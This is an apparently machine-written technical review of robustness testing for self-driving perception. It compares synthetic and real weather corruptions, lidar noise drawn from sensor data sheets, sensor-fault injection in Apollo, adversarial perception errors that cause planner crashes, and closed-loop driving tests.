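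They also recorded each network's lowest score on any of the fifteen corruptions. This worst-case score correlated slightly better with performance on ACDC than the average score did, but the worst-case and average scores were so closely related that the researchers consider them interchangeable.

The fog result is probably poor because the suite's fog ignores distance, so it hardly tests how well a network handles contrast that fades as objects get farther away. The brightness corruption lightens the picture, which makes it an odd substitute for night. Darkening the picture by electron counts, as Pais and colleagues did, would be a fairer test of night performance.

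Frost, which overlays a photograph of ice on the picture, predicted the designs' order in real fog better than synthetic fog did, though this may be chance. If the 26 designs were independent samples, the 95% interval would be −0.04 to 0.65 for synthetic fog and 0.40 to 0.84 for frost. But six of the designs are different sizes of one network, SegFormer, so the real uncertainty is larger. The result for snow is more certain, with an interval of 0.72 to 0.94.

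*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) also reports a strong correlation between real and synthetic corruptions, but it shouldn't count as independent evidence. It comes from the same institutes, lists Agnihotri as its contact and repeats much of the same text, and Agnihotri and colleagues used its software for their own comparison. It also tests 61 object detectors, but only on synthetic corruptions, so it doesn't show whether they would rank in the same order in real weather.

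### The same order with different misses

A synthetic test can find the wrong faults even if its results correlate perfectly with those from real weather. In an invented example, a team places 100 mannequins around a test track and photographs them in clear air and again in fog. It then adds synthetic fog to the clear pictures and counts the mannequins that each of four networks misses.

| Network | Missed in synthetic fog | Missed in real fog | Missed in both |
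|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 20 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 30 | 3 |
| C | 15 | 40 | 6 |
| D | 20 | 50 | 10 |

The networks rank in the same order in synthetic and real fog. The correlation is exactly 1, because each network's misses in real fog equal 10 plus twice its misses in synthetic fog. A team that only wants to pick the best network can safely use the synthetic test.

However, the miss counts from synthetic fog are far too low. Real fog causes 2.5 to 4 times as many misses. If the team accepted any network with at most ten misses, A and B would pass in synthetic fog, but no network would pass in real fog.

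The last column shows that the mannequins each network misses in synthetic fog and in real fog also overlap only as much as expected by chance. Network D misses 20% of all the mannequins in synthetic fog. If the two sets of misses were unrelated, the 50 mannequins it misses in real fog would include 20% that it also misses in synthetic fog, or 10, which matches the table. An engineer who studied the five mannequins that network A misses in synthetic fog would learn about only one of the 20 that it misses in real fog.

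Agnihotri and colleagues couldn't make this check because their synthetic and real pictures show different cars and people. It requires paired recordings with every object in the same place, which are easy to make with mannequins but very hard to make in traffic. A network can also miss the same object in both tests while using different parts of the picture in each, so studies of simulators also compare which parts the network used to make a detection.

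### What the score on ordinary pictures already predicts

Synthetic and real scores can also correlate because some networks are better at everything. If the best network in clear weather is usually the best in fog too, almost any test will seem to predict the ranking in fog. A corruption test is worth running only if it provides information that the score on ordinary pictures doesn't.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, corrected for this in a study of 204 image classifiers. They first fitted a curve β that predicts a classifier's accuracy on a new set of photographs from its accuracy a₁ on the standard test. They then measured how far its actual accuracy a₂ on the new photographs exceeds the prediction:

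effective robustness = a₂ − β(a₁)

For example, if classifiers that score 80% on the standard test typically score 68% on the new photographs, one of them that scores 70% there has an effective robustness of two percentage points.

The new photographs came from ImageNetV2, a set collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. Accuracy on the standard test predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. After Taori and colleagues removed the effect of standard accuracy, robustness to synthetic corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to the new photographs. Some classifiers had become much more robust to corruptions but gained little or no robustness to the new photographs.

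This is good evidence against treating a corruption score as a general measure of robustness. It is weaker evidence about weather, since the photographs in ImageNetV2 differ from the originals in how people selected them, not in fog or snow. The researchers also found that some corruptions, including brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted the results on new photographs better than others, though none did so consistently.

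Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) tested 21 classifiers in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* and showed that the choice of corruptions matters too. They sorted 40 corruptions into six groups, such as blurs, colour distortions and changes of lighting. Two corruptions tended to share a group if training on one helped with the other. They then built thousands of small test suites and compared how much accuracy the classifiers lost on each suite with how much they lost on five sets of unaltered but unusual pictures, including sketches and objects seen from odd angles.

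Suites of six corruptions from only two groups had an average correlation of 0.67 with the unaltered pictures. Suites with one corruption from each of the six groups averaged 0.72, and suites with three from each averaged 0.75. The standard suite and a companion set from the same developers averaged between 0.65 and 0.70. A broad, balanced suite therefore predicts slightly better than the standard one, and with six corruptions it takes less computation to run.

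These values are much higher than 0.24, probably in large part because Laugros and colleagues didn't subtract what the ordinary score predicts. Agnihotri and colleagues didn't subtract it either, and they don't report how well the score on clean Cityscapes pictures predicts the score on ACDC. Their 0.759 could therefore be high in large part because some networks are better in any weather.

### Generating the bad weather with a diffusion model

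A 2024 study from valeo.ai, the research laboratory of the car-parts maker Valeo, includes the missing baseline. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, Loiseau, Vu and colleagues tested 40 segmentation networks, again trained only on Cityscapes. They generated new pictures instead of filtering existing ones, using Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, guided by a written description.

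The researchers trained an add-on to Stable Diffusion on Cityscapes pictures and their labels, so that it would draw a street matching a given label map, with cars and people in the marked places. They then gave it the label maps of the validation pictures and descriptions ending in "in snow", "in fog" and so on. Each label map is also the correct answer for the new picture, so nobody has to label it. The method doesn't need recordings of bad weather from the road either.

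The table shows how well two scores predicted the networks' results on real pictures. The weather pictures come from ACDC, and the pictures of Indian streets come from another dataset.

| Real pictures | Correlation with clean Cityscapes score | Correlation with score on generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| India | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Fog | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Rain | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Snow | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Night | 0.39 | 0.85 |

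The generated images did not improve on the ranking of models from clean images for fog, but they improved it a great deal for snow and night. The more real conditions differ from the training data, the less useful the score on clean images is and the more useful a specialized test becomes.

In the table, the suite's simple fog filter has a correlation of 0.349, less than half of the 0.78 that Loiseau and colleagues got from clean pictures. The two studies used different sets of networks, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that a team could rank its networks for real fog better by testing them on clean pictures than by adding the suite's fog. The suite's simple snow filter, at 0.867, did about as well as the generated snow and far better than clean pictures, so it seems to be enough for ranking networks in snow.

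Producing better synthetic fog takes more expertise or more memory. A dedicated simulator based on the physics of fog reached 0.82, but writing one takes expert knowledge of each condition. A larger version of Stable Diffusion reached 0.89 for fog and 0.93 for India, but it needs so much memory that the researchers used it in only one experiment. About 500 generated pictures were enough for a stable result.

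The researchers' example of four networks in snow shows what kind of agreement this is. The scores are mIoU in percent.

| Network | Clean | Generated snow | Real snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 69.5 | 34.4 | 36.6 |
| DeepLab | 80.8 | 40.7 | 45.0 |
| SegFormer | 80.9 | 43.9 | 57.3 |
| SETR | 76.9 | 46.5 | 61.7 |

Scores on the generated snow rank all four networks correctly, whereas clean scores put SETR, the best network in real snow, third. But the generated-snow scores are off by two points for MobileNet and by 15 for SETR. They also shrink the gap between DeepLab and SegFormer from 12 points to three, so an engineer might dismiss a difference that matters a lot on the road. Part of the error could come from mistakes by the generator. If it draws a bush where the label map has a person, every network that correctly labels the bush loses points.

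Loiseau and colleagues recommend their method as a first step to filter out weak prototypes before tests on real data, and the results support that use. The researchers also generated streets with floods and burning buildings. Generated pictures would be most useful for such rare scenes, but without matching real pictures, nobody can check whether the ranking of the networks is correct.

### Real snow and fog in Beijing

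In *S2R-Bench*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked at scores rather than rankings. In the winter of 2023–24 they drove about 700 kilometres in and around Beijing with a camera, a lidar and two radars, in light and moderate snow, in fog, in strong light and in tunnels. Their 10,117 labelled frames also include clear-weather recordings and simulated data made by applying four existing corruption toolkits to some of the clear-weather frames.

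The table gives the average precision for cars, on a scale from 0 to 100, of a camera network (SMOKE) and a lidar network (PointPillars), both trained only on the clear-weather frames. The ranges cover results from the different toolkits.

| Condition | Camera, real | Camera, simulated | Lidar, real | Lidar, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light snow | 25.2 | 21.8–31.4 | 54.1 | 15.1–33.2 |
| Moderate snow | 9.1 | 15.4–22.4 | 58.2 | 18.6–33.2 |
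| Fog | 7.9 | 22.7–30.6 | 37.6 | 24.4 |
| Strong light | 22.4 | 15.5–31.5 | 31.1 | 24.6–33.2 |

The camera columns leave out the Robo3D toolkit. With it, the camera network scored 38.8 in every condition, which suggests the toolkit hadn't changed the pictures.

For the camera, the simulated fog was much too easy. Even the harshest version gave a score almost three times as high as real fog. The lidar result, which suggests that simulated snow is much too harsh, is doubtful. The lidar score of 33.2 recurs for different conditions and toolkits, so it is probably the score on unaltered scans. If so, the network did far better in real snow (58.2) than in clear weather. Snow can't have made the cars easier to find, so the snowy recordings must show easier scenes, perhaps with more cars close by.

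The real and simulated frames show different streets, which affects every row. If the camera network scored 38.8 on unaltered pictures, its score fell by 8 to 16 points in simulated fog and by 31 points on the real foggy recordings. Some of the difference between these drops comes from the fog filters and some from the scenes, and the experiment can't separate the two.

Wang and colleagues count a simulation as good if its score is within 30% of the real one. This is a generous threshold, since a simulated score of 36 would count as good when the real score is 50. A simulation can also meet it when the network does badly on both real and simulated data. In one experiment, the camera network trained on simulated data scored 4.55 on both real and simulated strong light. The researchers describe this as a perfect match, although a network with that score finds hardly any cars.

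They argue that simulated benchmarks can't assess robustness in the real world, but their results support only the narrower claim that a network's score in simulated fog or snow can be far from its score on real recordings. They tested only three networks, each built for different sensor data, so they couldn't check whether simulation ranks networks correctly. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Agnihotri and colleagues. A carmaker can use synthetic snow to choose between two networks, but it can't cite the resulting score in a safety case as the expected performance in real snow.

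Training the camera network on the real bad-weather recordings also raised its score, from 7.9 to 21.5 in real fog and from 9.1 to 22.0 in moderate snow. Part of this gain may come from having more data, since the bad-weather training set was roughly twice as large as the clear-weather one.

### When a network has trained on the test noise

The segmentation networks in Agnihotri's and Loiseau's studies were all trained on clean Cityscapes images. The correlations in both studies therefore apply to networks trained without synthetic weather, and may not hold if a company adds synthetic fog to its training data.

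In the mannequin example, suppose the team trains a fifth network on the same synthetic fog it uses for the test. The network misses only two mannequins in synthetic fog, so the rule from the other four networks predicts 14 misses in real fog. But the network may have learned to undo that particular filter and still miss 40 mannequins in real fog, as many as network C. The synthetic test would then rank it first, although A and B miss fewer in real fog.

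A team that uses a synthetic score to compare networks trained with different noise models should first check the ranking on at least a small set of real recordings. The check should include some networks that were trained on the test corruption and some that weren't.

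## Lidar noise within and beyond the sensor's specification

Testers can estimate realistic lidar noise more easily from a data sheet than from recordings of bad weather, because manufacturers publish the measurement error of a working sensor. This error is a few centimetres. The data sheet doesn't cover the larger errors that occur when a bumpy road knocks the lidar out of position, which can misplace a distant car by more than a metre.

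### How a lidar measures distance

A lidar sends out a short laser pulse, waits for the reflection and calculates the distance from the delay t and the speed of light c:

r = c t / 2

The division by two accounts for the trip out and back. A timing error of 0.13 nanoseconds changes the measured distance by 2 centimetres. The sensor sweeps its beams around the car, and each reflection it detects becomes one point. A scan in the KITTI dataset has 100,000 to 120,000 points.

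Manufacturers describe range error with two figures, accuracy and precision. Ouster's *OS0 rev7 datasheet* defines accuracy as the difference between the true distance and the mean of 100 measurements of a static target, and precision as the standard deviation of the individual measurements. An accuracy error can shift all the points on a surface together, while precision errors vary from one measurement to the next and partly average out.

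Accuracy and precision both depend on the surface. The OS2's accuracy of 3 centimetres applies only to matt surfaces. Ouster's *OS2 data sheet v2.0 Rev C* (2020) gives 10 centimetres for retroreflectors, which send light straight back to its source, as many road signs do. On a dark surface that reflects 10% of the light, the precision is 2.5 centimetres up to 30 metres away, 4 centimetres up to 60 metres and 8 centimetres beyond that.

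Dark surfaces also return less light, and the sensor may miss a weak return. For such a surface in bright sunlight, Ouster's *OS1 rev6 datasheet* gives a detection probability above 90% at 45 metres and above 50% at 55 metres. A black car could therefore lose up to a tenth of its points at 45 metres and up to half at 55 metres.

### Noise from the data sheet

Pham, Yang and Yang, in *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications*, built a test from figures like these. They posted the first version, already mentioned for its small shifts and deleted points, in 2024 and presented the final one at the ASE software engineering conference in November 2025. Their program, SORBET, makes four kinds of change to a scan:

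- Range error, the shift of up to 2 centimetres, affects the whole scan or only the labelled obstacles. In one version all the selected points move in the same direction.
- "False positives" delete one point in 10,000.
- Changes in reflectivity remove 60% of an obstacle's points, roughly the difference between a white car and a black one, or add 67%, roughly the difference between a blue car and a white one.
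- Distance-dependent range error moves an obstacle's points by 2.5, 4 or 8 centimetres, following the OS2's precision figures.

Some of these match the specification only loosely. A false positive is a point recorded where there is no object, so a simulation of false positives should add ten to twelve stray points to each scan. Deleting that many points simulates dropped points instead. The precision figures are standard deviations, not limits, so if the errors follow a normal distribution, about a third of a real OS2's measurements are off by more than the stated figure. The reflectivity percentages come from another group's experiment with car colours.

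The recordings already contain the original sensor's noise. If SORBET adds independent noise with the same spread, the total spread is √2 (about 1.4) times that of a healthy sensor.

### Results for five detectors

The researchers applied 15 variants of these changes to 3,769 KITTI scans and ran five detectors on them. Four come from research groups: PointPillar and PointRCNN (both 2019), VoxelRCNN (2020) and TED (2023). The fifth is part of Apollo 5.5, the self-driving software of the Chinese company Baidu.

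In the table, "range error" is the version that moves points throughout the scan with normally distributed noise. The detection percentages compare the number of obstacles found before and after the change.

| Detector | Obstacles found in unaltered scans | Difference with range error | Difference with 60% of points removed | Boxes moved over 10 cm by range error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TED | 13,064 | 3.0% | 9.8% | 1.6% |
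| PointPillar | 13,296 | 6.1% | 20.8% | 4.5% |
| VoxelRCNN | 11,908 | 6.4% | 15.0% | 7.4% |
| Apollo | 9,777 | 6.4% | 20.1% | 16.0% |
| PointRCNN | 13,047 | 13.9% | 23.5% | 19.1% |

With uniform noise, the difference for PointRCNN rose to 17.5%. A detector that loses objects under errors this small could fail on an ordinary day, so developers should worry more about the range-error results than about a low score in simulated snow.

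The largest losses come from removing 60% of the points, which is also the least realistic change. Suppose a white car returns 100 points and a black one 40. SORBET removes 60% from both, which leaves the black car with 16, fewer than any ordinary paint would leave. The 23.5% figure therefore probably overstates the effect of dark paint.

TED was the most robust detector. Pham and colleagues attribute this to its use of additional depth information, but in the first version of the paper they also note that TED and VoxelRCNN detect only cars, which are larger than pedestrians and cyclists and so are less affected by small shifts.

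Pham and colleagues report that the detectors amplify a 2-centimetre shift five to eight times. This figure is misleading because, in the first version, they calculate the medians only from boxes that moved by more than 10 centimetres. That cutoff is already five times the shift, so no median could be lower. For every detector in the table, at least 80% of the boxes moved less than 10 centimetres.

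The test that moves an obstacle's points in one direction is more informative because the tester knows what should happen. If all the points on a car move up to 2 centimetres to the left, its bounding box should move about as far. But 21% of PointRCNN's boxes moved by more than 10 centimetres, compared with 0.7% of TED's.

With only one or two points deleted from an obstacle, the number of obstacles Apollo found differed by 2.5%, and 12.5% of its boxes moved by more than 10 centimetres. The researchers explain that Apollo adds up the confidence of all the points in a region and discards the region if the total falls below a threshold, so a single point can determine whether a region is kept. Random variation may also contribute, since some of the detectors give slightly different results on identical scans. Moving points all over the obstacles raised the share of displaced boxes only to about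 13%. Running Apollo twice on the same unaltered scans would show how many boxes move because of random variation alone.

Retraining helped a little with range error. The researchers retrained three detectors on a mixture of one third original and two thirds altered scans, which reduced the differences in detection by 0.8% to 10.6%. Training on scans with 60% of the obstacle points removed had a larger effect. The detectors then found 6.5% to 10.8% more obstacles in such scans but 4.4% to 5.1% fewer in the original ones.

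### From a shifted box to a predicted path

A self-driving car uses an obstacle's recent positions to predict where it will go next. To see how box errors affect these predictions, Pham and colleagues added errors measured with Apollo's detector to the inputs of two prediction programs. They ran Trajectron++, a research program, on 150 recorded scenes, and Apollo's predictor in a simulator where another car drove in the next lane.

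If a car 1.73 metres wide is in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane, each side is (3.6 − 1.73) / 2, or about 0.94 metres, from the lane line. The average sideways error of the prediction was below 0.16 metres for Trajectron++ and below 0.3 metres for Apollo, so the predicted car stayed in its lane.

The worst 1% of predictions were much further off. The largest amplification in the paper is a factor of 25.6, where a sideways error of 3 centimetres grew to 77 centimetres, which still keeps the car in its lane. An error of 6 centimetres in every frame grew to 1.14 metres, enough to cross the lane line. Errors along the road reached almost 22 metres in the first version of the paper, but single values are unreliable because Apollo's predictions fluctuated a lot in the simulator.

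The effect on driving was mild. Apollo sometimes stopped briefly for no reason, but it kept to its planned path. The experiment also relied on an assumption about how errors repeat over time, because KITTI's scans are not consecutive. This assumption affects the results, since the same 6-centimetre error grew to 0.27 metres instead of 1.14 when it appeared in only one frame out of three. Lidar recordings with consecutive frames would show the actual pattern.

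### Whether the usual lidar noise is too strong

Pham and colleagues argue that earlier tests chose noise levels without a clear physical cause and often went far beyond the errors of a working sensor. They cite shifts of 5 centimetres along each axis, which give a total shift of √(5² + 5² + 5²), or 8.7 centimetres, more than four times their own limit.

This argument applies to benchmarks that are still in use. *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes one with 27 corruptions for the driving datasets KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) reports scores on it averaged over all five severities. As with the standard image suite, an average that weights all severities equally doesn't show how well a detector handles ordinary sensor noise.

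However, 2 centimetres is a strict limit even for a sensor working within its specification. The OS2's precision is 2.5 centimetres on a nearby dark surface, so 42% of its errors would exceed the limit if they were normally distributed. Beyond 60 metres, where the precision is 8 centimetres, 80% would. A shift of 5 centimetres is therefore ordinary for a distant dark car but excessive for a bright one next to the vehicle, so it is a mistake to apply the same large shift to the whole scan.

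To show that their range error differs from the usual Gaussian noise, the researchers compared the two with a z-test and got z = −62.0, with p below 0.001. A z-test divides the difference between two averages by its statistical uncertainty:

z = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is the average, s the spread and n the number of values in each group. The averages presumably measure how far the points moved, since signed errors would average about zero in both groups. A z of −62 rules out chance, so the two noise models produce different data.

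But z alone doesn't show whether the difference is large, because it grows with the number of values as well as with the difference. If both groups have the same standard deviation and 100,000 values each, about the number of points in a scan, z = −62 means that the averages differ by 0.28 standard deviations. With 1,000 values each, the same z would mean a difference of 2.8 standard deviations.

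The z-test can't show which noise is more realistic, because neither group contains measured errors from a real lidar. It also doesn't show that a detector would respond differently to the two. It is unclear which noise the researchers used for comparison, because the 2024 version gives a z of −62 for a different benchmark. Their case for smaller noise rests on the data sheets, and the z-test adds little. A better check would be to point a lidar at fixed targets, as Ouster does to measure accuracy, and compare the errors with both noise models.

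### Blocked lenses and misaligned lidars

A sensor's specification no longer applies once the sensor is dirty, damaged or out of position. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested such faults on Apollo, which combines camera and lidar. They wrote noise models for 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults and ran Apollo through 100 simulated traffic scenarios with each fault.

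The program drove the car through each scenario with and without the fault. It counted a safety violation if, only in the run with the fault, the car hit something, obstructed other road users, broke a speed limit, ran a red light, or failed to reach its destination. A search program adjusted the fault's settings to cause as much trouble as possible. The table gives the average number of scenarios, out of 100, in which the search produced violations.

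| Fault | Camera | Lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor tilted | 0.6 | 95.0 |
| Sensor shifted | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |
| Rain or snow on the sensor | 10.2 (rain), 22.6 (snow) | 85.8 |

Even the mildest lidar fault, electronic noise from the sensor's circuits, caused violations in 51 scenarios. The worst camera fault, a broken lens, caused them in 34.2, a covered lens in 25.8, and mist on the lens in almost none. Apollo relies on the lidar to locate obstacles and uses the camera mainly to identify them, so the lidar can make up for a misaligned camera but not the other way round. A system that relied more on its cameras might give very different results.

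A tilted lidar is so harmful because it shifts all of an object's points together, so averaging them doesn't remove the error. If the lidar turns sideways by 2 degrees, a car 40 metres away appears about 1.4 metres to the side, which could put it in the wrong lane. By contrast, independent errors with a spread of 2 centimetres shrink to 0.2 centimetres when a detector averages over 100 points.

When a camera colour fault tinted the image red, Apollo mistook a green traffic light for a red one and stopped. A yellow tint made it mistake a yellow light for green and drive on.

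The search looks for the worst settings, and the counts depend on how severe the faults are allowed to be, so they are not failure rates. A needless stop that blocks traffic also counts the same as a collision. Tian and colleagues leave the severity of the violations to later work.

The researchers also compared their noise models with generic corruptions from an earlier benchmark, using the same scenarios and search. Gaussian noise in the lidar data caused 41.1 violations, against 51 for their model of faulty circuits. Generic misalignment caused 52.5, against 95.9 when their program tilted and shifted both sensors. They conclude that their noise models find violations more effectively, but this doesn't make the models more realistic. A harsher noise model will usually find more violations, whether or not real sensors ever fail so badly.

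Their experiments with a real car are better evidence. They covered parts of the lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, moved the lidar by hand and shone a bright torch at both sensors. Cardboard boxes stood in for other road users. They repeated scenarios that had led to violations in the simulator, ten for each fault, in five rounds.

| Fault on the real car | Violations reproduced, average |
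|---|---|
| Lens partly covered | 60% |
| Confetti on the lens | 62% |
| Lidar tilted | 82% |
| Lidar shifted | 80% |
| Strong light on camera and lidar | 92% |

Most of the simulated failures were therefore real weaknesses, and the share was higher for the lidar than for the camera. But the test included only scenarios that the faulty car had failed in the simulator. To find out how many real failures the simulator misses, the researchers would also have to repeat scenarios that the car had passed there.

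Added points can cause a false alarm instead of a missed detection. In *FuzzSense* (2025), Roberts, Teply and colleagues inserted a patch of points into the lidar data of Autoware, an open-source driving program, as it drove through a simulated city. A patch about 30 metres ahead and outside the lane had no unsafe effect. When they moved it towards the middle of the planned path, Autoware treated it as an obstacle and planned to slow down. A patch close to the car made the car stop completely, because Autoware couldn't find a way around it. The researchers present this as a first trial of their software, not a statistical evaluation. A healthy lidar is unlikely to produce such a patch, since the ten to twelve stray points that Ouster's rate implies for a KITTI scan would be scattered around the car. If the lidar is the only sensor, stopping for a dense group of points in the road is reasonable,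 so avoiding this false alarm may require checking the lidar against a camera.

### The cost of going beyond the data sheet

Testing a detector with specification-based noise takes little time or money. SORBET makes 15 variants of 3,769 scans, for a total of 56,535 altered scans. On one computer, PointPillar can process them all in about 28 minutes, at 0.03 seconds per scan, and Apollo in about seven hours, at 0.46 seconds per scan. The recordings already have labels, and the data sheet is free. A team could run the test on every new version of its detector.

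Tian's method needs a simulator and far more computing. With 24 faults, 100 scenarios and four initial settings for each combination, the search starts with up to 9,600 simulated drives. If each drive takes 30 seconds, the search runs for up to 80 hours before it starts improving the settings.

Testing a detector with noise within the lidar's specification takes little effort and has a sound basis, because the manufacturer states how large a working sensor's errors are. But passing this test shows only that the detector can cope with a lidar that is working properly. TED, the most robust detector in Pham's test, would still place a car 1.4 metres to the side if its lidar had turned by 2 degrees. To test for such faults realistically, a team needs to know how far and how often lidars tilt in use, which it would have to learn from its fleet's maintenance records.

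## From a missed detection to a driving failure

A missed detection affects safety only if it changes how the car drives. The planner is the program that uses the list of detected objects to choose the car's path and speed. It will usually choose the same path if the perception network misses a parked car on the far side of the road, but missing a braking car directly ahead may cause a crash. Recall and mAP count both misses equally.

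### Which misses cause a collision

The timing of a miss matters as much as its position. Suppose a camera takes ten frames a second and films a pedestrian for ten seconds. Network A misses the pedestrian in every tenth frame, and network B misses them in ten consecutive frames. Both have a recall of 90%. A tracker uses an object's last known position and motion to fill short gaps, so it hides all of A's misses. B's gap lasts about a second, which is long enough for some trackers to delete the pedestrian, and a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in that time.

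In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) at the British self-driving company Five AI searched for missed detections that cause crashes. Using CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, they hid one vehicle at a time from the planner and noted which omissions caused a collision. For each of those vehicles, they shortened the gap in detection to roughly the briefest that still led to a crash. A second search then restored detections at random, with small errors in position and angle, and kept a change if the car still crashed and the perception score rose.

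| Scenario | Missed detections, first search | Missed detections, second search | Average position error, second search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn across traffic | 48 | 1 | 12 cm |
| Overtaking a stationary car | 63 | 2 | 21 cm |
| Right turn | 70 | 6 | 14 cm |
| Following a car that overtakes | 69 | 35 | 5 cm |
| Following a car in lane | 172 | 63 | 55 cm |

In the left turn, one missed detection among 384 was enough to cause a driving failure when it coincided with small errors at the worst moment. Most of the error sequences scored better than 99% of the scenes that a real detector, BEVFusion, had processed, so a high perception score doesn't guarantee a safe drive.

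These crashes are probably rare. Small random changes to the errors usually prevented them, and before the search the researchers had sampled typical detector errors 100 times in each scenario without seeing a collision. But 100 samples are weak evidence, because by the formula used earlier for held-out noise families, the collision rate in each scenario could still be up to 3%, at 95% confidence.

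### Recorded frames and closed-loop tests

Most tests described so far use recorded frames, where the network's output has no effect on the next picture. In a closed-loop test, the car acts on its perception and its actions change what it sees next. If s is the state of the road and the car at time t, f the perception network, π the planner and a the resulting action, then

a(t) = π(f(s(t))), and s(t+1) depends on s(t) and a(t)

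In a recording, s(t+1) is whatever happened on the day, regardless of a(t).

The two kinds of test can disagree because steering errors accumulate. Suppose a corruption makes a lane-keeping network steer so that the car points one degree too far to the left. In recorded frames, a human driver keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so the error stays at one degree and looks harmless. In a closed loop at 20 metres per second, the car drifts sideways by 0.35 metres each second. With the 0.94 metres of room calculated in the previous section, it crosses the lane line after 2.7 seconds unless the network corrects the drift. As the car drifts, its camera also views the road from positions that may be missing from the network's training data, which can make the errors worse.

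The disagreement can also occur in the opposite direction. A car that brakes for a weak detection gains time and a closer view, so the next frames may confirm or rule out the object. A recording from a car that didn't brake can't show this recovery.

### Choosing 32 corruptions for a moving car

Lambertenghi and colleagues tested image corruptions both on single frames and in a closed loop. They searched 2,943 papers and catalogued 38 corruptions in eight families: noise, blur, weather, distortion, geometric changes, graphic patterns, colour changes, and pictures redrawn by a generative network.

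Five of the methods were rejected because they didn't produce valid driving pictures. Rotation can turn the road upside down, shearing pushes part of it out of the frame, and reflection duplicates it. The two generative methods either produced unrealistic textures and colours or worked only on pictures like those in their training data.

A sixth corruption, zoom blur, was too slow. The faster of the two simulators shows 30 frames a second, which leaves 33.3 milliseconds to process each frame. On an Apple M1 processor, most corruptions took less than 10 milliseconds per frame, but zoom blur took 95.6. The car would have steered using an image almost three frames old, so a crash might have come from the delay instead of the blur.

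These times apply to pictures of 320 by 240 pixels. A full high-definition frame has 27 times as many pixels, so a filter that takes 5 milliseconds on the smaller picture could take 135 milliseconds on the full frame. A simulator that pauses until each picture is ready avoids the problem, but the test then runs slower than real time.

The remaining 32 still include effects that no weather or ordinary lens produces, such as swapped colour channels, dotted lines and zigzags. The selection removed pictures that a person couldn't use to drive, which is a looser requirement than realism.

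### Component results on single frames

For the single-frame test, the researchers used the segmentation network SegFormer and computer-generated street scenes from Virtual KITTI. They left out the geometric changes because the labels would have needed the same changes. SegFormer's IoU averaged 0.66 across classes on clean images.

Noise lowered the IoU the most, to 0.50 when averaged over its five types and all severities. Distortion lowered it to 0.58, blur to 0.60, colour changes to 0.61 and weather filters to 0.63. Graphic patterns left it almost unchanged at 0.65. The worst single corruptions were impulse noise and sample pairing, which blends one region of the picture into another. The IoU averaged 0.41 for each and fell to about 0.2 at the highest severity.

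### Whole-system results in two simulators

The closed-loop test used DAVE-2, a small network that turns a camera picture into steering and throttle commands without first listing the objects in it. The researchers trained one copy for the Udacity simulator and another for a simulator of Donkey Car, a radio-controlled car at one-sixteenth scale. For each corruption, each copy drove ten roads at five severities, making 50 runs. A run failed if the car left its lane or took more than 200 seconds. Without corruption, both copies completed every road.

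The percentages below come from adding up the published failure counts in each family. Saturation counts twice because the researchers tested increases and decreases separately.

| Family | Runs per simulator | Failed in Udacity | Failed in Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 250 | 13% | 1% |
| Blur | 200 | 10% | 4% |
| Weather filters | 250 | 33% | 14% |
| Distortion | 200 | 23% | 5% |
| Shifting and scaling | 100 | 55% | 45% |
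| Graphic patterns | 250 | 16% | 18% |
| Colour changes | 400 | 38% | 25% |

Shifting the image was among the most harmful changes, probably because a lane-keeping network steers by where the lane markings appear. A camera knocked out of position would have a similar effect, much as a tilted lidar misplaces every object. Zigzag lines caused no failures in either simulator.

About three quarters of the failures in each simulator were lane departures, and the rest were timeouts. A car could also drive badly and still pass. With Gaussian noise, the Udacity car completed 86% of its runs, but its average jitter, which measures how much it swerves within the lane, rose from 3% to 45%.

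The corruptions rank differently here than in the single-frame tests. Impulse noise, one of the two worst corruptions for SegFormer, caused only two failures in 100 drives. The snow filter barely affected SegFormer, with an IoU of 0.64, yet made the Udacity car fail 35 of 50 runs. Closing the loop may not explain the difference, because the two tests also used different networks, tasks and pictures. A clean comparison would test DAVE-2 on the same corruptions twice, first by scoring its steering on recorded frames and then by letting it drive. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite three earlier studies as evidence that recorded-frame tests miss system failures, but their own experiment doesn't establish whether this is true.

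The number of failures also depended on the simulator. The same snow filter caused only two failures in Donkey Car, while contrast changes caused 24 there and five in Udacity. The simulated cars have different physics and separately trained networks, so a failure rate from either simulator is weak evidence of how often a road car would fail.

### Retraining on the corrupted drives

To retrain DAVE-2, the researchers had it drive two new roads in the Udacity simulator under every corruption. A conventional controller, which knew the exact route, ran in the background and recorded the correct steering and throttle for each frame. After one training pass through this data, DAVE-2 drove a separate set of roads in the simulator's own weather. The published percentages fit 14 roads, although the paper mentions 15.

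| Weather in the simulator | Failures before retraining | Failures after |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 5 | 3 |
| Dawn | 6 | 5 |
| Dark and overcast | 7 | 2 |
| Rain | 8 | 3 |
| Snow | 9 | 3 |
| Moonlight | 11 | 3 |
| Starlight | 11 | 3 |
| Fog | 12 | 6 |

In the seven conditions other than clear weather, failures fell from 64 to 25 out of 98. The largest reported gain was from 5% to 85% success in dark and overcast conditions, but the 5% is probably a misprint for 50%, since there were seven failures on 14 roads. But driving became less smooth in most conditions, and jitter in clear weather rose from 2.3% to 5.2%.

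SegFormer's IoU also rose after one pass through corrupted frames from a new street scene, from 0.37 to 0.52 in simulated fog and from 0.39 to 0.65 in rain.

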